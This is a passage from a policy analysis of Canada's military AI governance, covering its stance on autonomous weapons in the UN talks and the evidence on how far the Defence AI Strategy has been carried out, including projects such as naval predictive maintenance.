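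The Pentagon has since become less enthusiastic about such checks. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth foresees in a January 2026 memo that AI agents will do everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

Canada's wording has also shifted. The 2017 defence policy promised "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal capabilities. In *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban*, the peace research institute Project Ploughshares asked for clarity on what that meant. The AI Strategy replaced this with "always" in 2024. In November 2025, Canada told other states that it wanted "meaningful human control where it is required" to uphold the laws of war (Government of Canada, 2025). That is weaker than "always" because it implies that some cases don't require human control.

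None of these phrases is law. In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Craig Martin (2026) finds that Canada has not enacted any meaningful domestic limits on military AI or on the development of autonomous weapons. The Treasury Board's rule for Levels III and IV, which can apply to decisions such as federal permits, requires specific points where a person can intervene and requires a person to make the final decision. The AI Strategy has no requirement this exact for military uses such as air strikes.

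### Canada's record in the UN talks

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In December 2019, Canada's prime minister asked the foreign minister to support international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. Project Ploughshares welcomed the change in *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy priority* (2020). *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons*, a later paper from the institute, concluded that the government had never carried out the mandate. In March 2022, Canada joined the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea in proposing "principles and good practices", which appeared to be voluntary. It did not join a rival proposal from 23 countries,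 including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, that called for limits on certain types of weapons.

Canada has still done substantive work in the talks. Martin credits it with papers on algorithmic bias and on how regulation could build on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Among other things, this law requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions before attacking.

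Since 2023 a group of government experts has worked on a draft known as the "rolling text". In September 2025 Brazil led 42 states in declaring the draft ready for negotiation. According to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, France, Germany and 12 other NATO members were among them. By March 2026 more than 70 states, over half of the convention's parties, supported this position. In July 2026 Martin was still urging Canada to support negotiations on the text, which suggests that Canada hadn't joined these states.

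The government gave its own view in a working paper in November 2025. Canada had planned to deliver it as a statement at that year's meeting of the parties, but the meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Canada praised the experts' "incremental progress" and stressed that humanitarian law already binds every state, whatever the technology, but did not call for a treaty.

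The convention's Review Conference followed in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots had urged states in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) to use the conference to mandate negotiations on a legal instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such a mandate. Canada did not join them, and the proposal failed. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Because the parties decide by consensus, Canada accepted this result, as did states that wanted much more.

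### Voluntary agreements

Canada has been more willing to sign non-binding documents. In November 2023 it endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Endorsing states agree to review weapons for legality, train the people who use AI, test systems thoroughly and be able to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't require a human in the loop.

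NATO's six principles of responsible use, from 2021, don't require one either. Under them, military AI should be lawful, accountable, explainable, reliable and governable, and its developers and users should reduce bias. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. In the AI Strategy, Canada promises to work with allies on integrating these principles, but its own statement on lethal force is already stricter.

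The Netherlands and South Korea began the broadest voluntary process, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 states, including Canada, supported the outcomes of both the 2023 and 2024 summits. At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the final document, *Pathways to Action*. Canada appears to have signed. The United States, which had endorsed the 2024 text, did not, and neither did China. Ariga describes a prisoner's dilemma in which states fear that accepting limits would put them at a disadvantage. She adds that some hesitate because they are unsure of their relations with Washington or Beijing.

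### Whether Canada should back a treaty

Martin calls Canada's ambiguity "understandable" but thinks it is no longer useful. The rolling text closely matches Canada's stated goals of meaningful human control and compliance with humanitarian law. Most parties support it, and Canada has a record of leading on humanitarian treaties. Martin points to the International Committee of the Red Cross and a growing number of legal scholars, who argue that weapons with little or no human supervision can't comply with humanitarian law in every situation. If they are right, existing law needs specific rules to make it work. He also argues that weapons with very little supervision have probably already been used in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran. Activists cited by ABC News say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread, so there may still be time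 to set rules before armies depend on them.

Project Ploughshares has long wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. It objected to the 2022 proposal partly because the phrase "good practices" implies that states have already accepted the weapons and only need to use them well.

The government hasn't published a full justification for its position. Its 2025 paper suggests two reasons for waiting: humanitarian law already applies, and states are still clarifying key concepts. The second reason is partly persuasive, since states still dispute what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. But a decade of clarifying concepts hasn't settled the definition, and negotiating a treaty is one of the main ways to settle it.

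Project Ploughshares suspects that the positions of key allies explain part of Canada's reluctance. This is probably the most important reason, because Canada relies on the United States for continental defence and buys much of its equipment there. A treaty that bound Canada but not the United States, Russia or China could complicate joint operations without restraining the countries with the most advanced weapons.

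The record of other allies weakens this argument. France, Germany and a dozen other NATO members supported negotiations without leaving the alliance's joint plans. Canada led the effort for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States never joined, and the two countries' forces have continued to train and fight alongside each other. Because of NORAD, Canada is tied more closely to American systems than Germany is, so a treaty could cause it more problems. Those problems would depend on the final text, and a country that takes part in drafting can ask for a clause on joint operations with states that haven't signed.

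## Evidence of what has been carried out

The most thorough public review of Defence's data work is an evaluation published by the department's own review branch in November 2023, four months before the AI Strategy. It assessed how well DND/CAF had used data to support decisions from July 2017 to the end of 2022. There seems to be no comparable review of AI yet, only announcements, budget documents and a few project descriptions.

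### The 2023 evaluation

The Department of National Defence's evaluators asked nine L1s to name systems they had recently developed to support decisions, and identified 14. Nine were working, at least in their core functions, and five were still in development. The evaluators also interviewed 49 people, some from other federal organisations, and read the records of four governance committees going back to 2018.

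Most of these systems were dashboards, reports or portals, and few if any were AI. One showed the navy where its sailors were posted and why some were unavailable, and another tracked recruiting in five regions. The closest to machine prediction was a finance tool for estimating year-end spending.

The evaluators made six findings:

1. DND/CAF had laid important foundations, such as new policies and analytics software, but had been slow to build practical systems that use data to support decisions.
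2. They had no common priorities for choosing which systems to build.
3. The CAF had not worked out what they needed most, so the branches that support them couldn't plan around it.
4. Teams built useful systems when they had a clear need and understood the data.
5. Responsibility for digital work was unclear, and the relevant committees were becoming less active.
6. DND/CAF did not yet manage data as an asset of the whole organisation.

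Six of the 14 systems began unofficially, supervisors requested five, and command requested only three. The L1s had almost no contact with each other about this work. The army and the command that runs joint operations each built their own "Common Operating Picture", although everyone is meant to share one. Five projects meant to serve all of Defence, in areas such as supply chains, moved slowly or stalled.

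Only one L1 told the evaluators that it was formally documenting its new system. Leaving a system undocumented is riskier in the CAF than in most organisations, because the only person who understands it can soon move to another job. *When the Teeth Eat the Tail* (Engen, 2023) describes an "addiction to mobility", with key people changing jobs every two to three years.

The navy's phone app for sailors shows how much work each L1 has to do when it learns alone. The team had never built an app when it started in 2018, and had to learn how to meet security rules and manage contractors. It spent about a year and a half on workshops with sailors before settling on the first four components. It helped that the navy's commander had asked for the app and kept supporting it. But another L1 that wanted an app would have had to learn much of this again.

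The teams behind all 14 systems had run into data problems and dealt with them along the way, so the evaluators advised caution about general efforts to improve data and "abstract data literacy activities". Four months later, the AI Strategy treated data literacy as essential. The evaluators' advice has some merit, because people learn faster about data they need. But the L1s chose which systems to put forward, so the sample probably left out projects that failed because of bad data. Bad data is also a bigger risk in machine learning than in a dashboard, because a commander may notice a dashboard that shows a ship in the wrong port, but nobody may notice a few thousand wrong labels in a model's training data.

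The evaluation has other limits, most of which the evaluators acknowledged. It relied heavily on interviews, and many of the systems were unfinished. It covered how teams had chosen and built their systems, but not whether anyone made better decisions with them.

The Department of National Defence's evaluators recommended setting priorities for all of DND/CAF, separate priorities for the CAF, and a governance system to communicate both and monitor progress. In response, management said the Digital Transformation Office would publish its authorities by October 2023 and criteria for ranking new systems by January 2024, and would set up joint governance with the Chief Information Officer by April 2025. The CAF would issue their own plan and directive by December 2023 and then create a Chief Operational Data Office. That office would give operational data a separate military lead, which could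 limit the Defence CDO's influence.

The first of these deadlines had already passed when the evaluation came out. Management also listed a directive from 2019 and the data order of 2021 among the activities of 2022–23, but it confirmed that the department had finally issued the Data Strategy's implementation plan. The merger of May 2024 put both offices under one head, which superseded the promise of joint governance. The department doesn't seem to have published a follow-up on the other commitments.

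### Money and staff

The Digital Services Group (DSG) had a budget of $718 million in 2025, compared with about $16 million for the old data branch in 2021–22. Neither figure shows the department's total spending on data and AI, so comparing them doesn't show how much that spending has grown. The branch's budget left out projects across Defence, and the DSG's covers networks, cyber security, software licences and much else that it inherited from the Chief Information Officer Group.

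In its 2025 briefing, the Department of National Defence wrote that the DSG lacked the resources to support and update essential systems. The group needed about $200 million more a year for upkeep and to reduce "technical debt", the accumulated cost of postponed updates, and another $100 million a year for new foundational systems, including a data-integration layer and cloud computing for information up to Top Secret.

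Together, these requests equal about 42% of the DSG's budget and less than 1% of the $33.9 billion that the department spent in 2024–25 (Department of National Defence, *Departmental Results Report 2024-25*, 2025). It isn't clear how much of the money the DSG received. Some of the need was predictable, because the department had warned in 2021 that vendor support for its main finance and supply software would end in 2027. In 2025 this software was still among the systems that the DSG could not properly support.

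A data-integration layer converts records from separate systems into a common form so that other programs can combine them. NORAD modernization will need something like it. If a long-range radar, a satellite and an F-35 all detect the same aircraft over the Arctic, their reports will give slightly different positions and times, in different formats and at different security levels. Without software to match these reports to one aircraft, each new sensor mostly gives operators another screen to watch, and an AI system can't usefully predict where the aircraft is going.

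Canada is already paying for sensors and research. The Department of National Defence is spending $1.28 billion on research and development for NORAD modernization from 2024–25 to 2027–28, and the government intends to develop an Arctic over-the-horizon radar with Australia. In the AI Strategy, the department expected to build AI into the command and surveillance network behind such sensors.

Some groundwork for combining their data already exists. Salt points to a cloud-based command and control system that the Canadian Air Defence Sector had introduced by January 2024. But the DSG's integration layer, which would also serve the F-35 and the new destroyers, was still only a funding request in 2025, so the sensors could well arrive before the software that makes them most useful.

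### What became of the strategy's promises

The Department of National Defence set up the AI Centre within months of the strategy's launch, making it the clearest example of a commitment carried out. In June 2026, the department wrote that the centre was "developing and sharing" playbooks, case studies, governance frameworks and an AI Project Inventory, which should help branches reuse each other's work. That wording does not show which of these are finished. The centre also runs an annual conference on AI in defence.

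In its results for 2024–25, the department reported that a "Defence AI Ethics Framework" guided the work of the AI Centre and a Defence Operational AI Lab. The department doesn't appear to have published the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it sets acceptable error rates or levels of human involvement.

| What the AI Strategy promised | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Centre | Done: in place since summer 2024 |
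| Ethics principles and risk framework | Partly done: the department refers to an ethics framework, but its text does not appear to be public |
| Governance model | Under way: the centre is developing and sharing governance frameworks |
| Standards, checklists and other tools | Under way: the centre is developing and sharing playbooks and guidance |
| Maturity assessment and performance indicators | No published results; the project inventory could supply part of a baseline |
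| Implementation directive | No published directive |
| Staged implementation plan with milestones | No published plan |
| Review of workforce needs | No published review; the centre works on general AI literacy |

Some of the missing documents may exist internally, since the centre shares its guidance with staff on an internal site. But without records from 2024, a maturity assessment in 2027 could only provide a baseline for measuring later progress.

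Publishing the project inventory, without its sensitive entries, would help show what has been carried out. In November 2025, the federal government launched a public register of more than 400 AI systems from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The entries range from early research to systems in daily use.

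Staff have one concrete set of rules, a guideline on generative AI from the Defence CDO. The Department of National Defence's *Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (2025) illustrates the danger of public AI tools with a fictional captain who pastes a sensitive note on troop deployments into one to improve the grammar. The department allows staff to use generative AI for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising reports, but only with unclassified data, and someone must review everything it produces. These limits are sensible for public tools, but they prevent staff from using AI for much of the work where it could help most. Salt also reports that classification rules can stop staff from using sensitive data with tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. The secure cloud in the DSG's funding request would be one way to solve this problem.

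Major equipment will take longer. The Department of National Defence's *Projects by Key Industrial Capabilities* lists 11 capital projects under artificial intelligence. Six should make their first deliveries before April 2030, but only two should be complete by then. The category is broad enough to include a fleet of tanker aircraft costing more than $5 billion, and AI is presumably a small part of that.

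### AI projects

The best-documented project is a study of whether AI could predict breakdowns on navy ships. The navy approached Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the department's science branch, in 2018. The navy's ships already had sensors that recorded the machinery's condition every half second. DRDC took three years of data from four systems on selected ships: the propulsion diesel engine, the diesel generator, the gearbox, and the shaft and propellers. It grouped the readings into five-minute blocks and labelled each block as normal or coming before a failure. Researchers used maintenance logs and deficiency reports to confirm the failures.

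They then trained autoencoders on the data. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. Engineers usually train one on readings from healthy machinery, which it learns to rebuild accurately. A large error on new readings suggests that something has changed, and the software raises an alarm when the error passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms.

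According to the Department of National Defence, the algorithms could predict the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 percent of the time. The department acknowledged false positives but didn't give a rate. Without that rate, a captain can't tell how likely an alarm is to be correct.

Suppose that 75 percent means the share of breakdowns that the software catches, and that a given system breaks down in 2% of weeks. Both are assumptions, not figures from the study. In 1,000 weeks there would be 20 breakdowns, and the software would catch 15. The value of an alarm then depends on how often the software raises one in the other 980 weeks:

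| Assumed false-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| 5% | 15 | 49 | 23% |
| 10% | 15 | 98 | 13% |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, about seven of every eight alarms would send sailors to inspect healthy machinery, and crews would probably start ignoring them. The share of correct alarms also depends on how often the system breaks down. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would rise from 23% to 63% if the system broke down in 10% of weeks. The department considered the results promising enough for more testing, which seems fair, but the results don't show the tool was ready for use at sea.

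The strategy's other detailed example is a chatbot for questions about military dress policy. The Digital Transformation Office built it from open-source software. It finds the passage most likely to answer a question and links to the policy so users can check the answer. Its developers put its accuracy at over 90 percent, but had deployed it only in test environments. Errors at that rate are tolerable for questions about uniforms, but would be much worse for questions about pay or medical benefits, where such a tool would save people the most trouble.

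On 6 October 2026, Thales announced a more ambitious navy project, a task order to bring AI agents into the maintenance and support of Arctic patrol ships and supply ships, using technology from Cohere, a Toronto AI company. The agents will automate selected support tasks and coordinate workflows under human oversight, and Cohere's co-founder says they can work without an outside connection. Thales calls this the navy's first use of agentic AI in such work. It has not reported any results. The navy first asked DRDC about predictive maintenance eight years before the announcement, but Thales mentions it only as something agents "could support" later.

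The federal government also has a financial interest in Cohere. On 29 October it committed to invest up to $1.6 billion in the company, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). A Canadian supplier gives Defence more control over its data. But the government will now profit if Cohere's products sell, which is a good reason for independent testing.

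There is less public information about AI in operations. Engen describes a tool at the Joint Targeting Intelligence Centre that maps relationships between potential targets. In 2021, Canada's immigration department urgently needed the names of Afghans who had worked for Canadian forces and had to leave the country. The names were in large quantities of paper files, so a team scanned the files over a weekend and used the targeting tool to extract thousands of names. The draft AI Strategy presented this as a success, but Engen considers it an indictment of Defence's record-keeping because the names should already have been in a database.

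Engen also found a $45 million navy contract from November 2022 for minehunting equipment, including underwater drones and sonar software that can recognise targets automatically. Contract records probably understate the use of AI, because the department has rarely used the procurement code for AI and has bought some under vaguer labels such as "informatics".

DRDC, with about 1,500 employees and a $400 million budget, does much of the research itself and pays companies for more. Engen lists contracts of $1.6 million and $1.8 million for outside help with machine learning. In 2024–25 the Department of National Defence tested AI-powered ground sensors that detect wildfire smoke. It also reported "operational prototypes" from the AI Centre and the IDEaS program in cyber defence, autonomous systems, and command and control. The department doesn't name these prototypes in the report's summary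 or identify any units that use them.

### Outside assessments

Engen is the most pessimistic of the outside observers. His review draws on public documents, contract records, correspondence and a 2022 draft of the AI Strategy. He traces much of the problem to the 1990s, when Canada cut resources for headquarters and support functions by 45 percent. Many of the clerks and archivists who kept records in order left just as digital files were spreading. Since then, he argues, the CAF have continued to favour combat units over the support work that AI depends on. He thought large-scale use of AI this decade was extremely unlikely without major changes in structure and culture.

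He has a strong argument on procurement. He cites research showing that Defence IT projects following the standard process between 2011 and 2015 took an average of 9.6 years. At that pace, a project started on the day the AI Strategy launched would finish in late 2033. Smaller purchases and changes to existing contracts, like the one with Thales, can move much faster.

Engen also worried that Defence would come to rely on AI to make up for its poor practices. Doing so looks more reasonable now than it did in 2023, because current models are much better at reading messy documents, but they still can't recover records that nobody kept.

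The CDA Institute, a defence think tank, published *Digital Transformation in the Canadian Armed Forces* in December 2024. The report summarises a roundtable held a year earlier, before the AI Strategy, with people from the military, government, industry and universities. It doesn't attribute comments to individuals, so readers can't tell which came from companies hoping to sell to Defence. Participants blamed Canada's problems on "a policy and process deficit" rather than a lack of technology. They also cited estimates that Canada was seven to ten years behind its allies, but the report gives no source or method for these.

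The roundtable's best evidence is that Defence moved quickly when the US Air Force told NATO members it was replacing voice requests for close air support with a digital system. Canadian troops would need compatible equipment to get American air support, and they had it 18 months after the army identified the need. This fits the evaluators' finding that teams succeed when the need is clear. It also suggests that Defence can achieve more with a deadline from an ally than with a general ambition to be "AI-enabled".

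Engen quotes a 2022 report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, which similarly concluded that DND/CAF had no overall architecture for managing military digitalization. In 2023, the department's own evaluators described a "patchwork" of systems.

These sources are not fully independent. Engen took some of his evidence from the department's draft strategy, and serving members of the military took part in the CDA Institute's discussion. Still, the department has little reason to exaggerate its failings, and its evaluators found the same separation between L1s when they examined particular systems.

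Salt is more hopeful. In his August 2025 paper, which draws on a conference of people from the Canadian defence community and industry, he calls the AI Centre "an excellent first step" but adds that debates must lead to tangible results. He also argues that AI is an equalizer because it gives all states similar starting points. That is partly true of commercial models, which Canada can buy as easily as many of its allies can, but much less true of secure clouds and well-kept data. The CDA Institute's participants expected Britain and Australia to join the United States in a shared secret cloud in 2025, while Salt still listed a secret cloud among Canada's needs.
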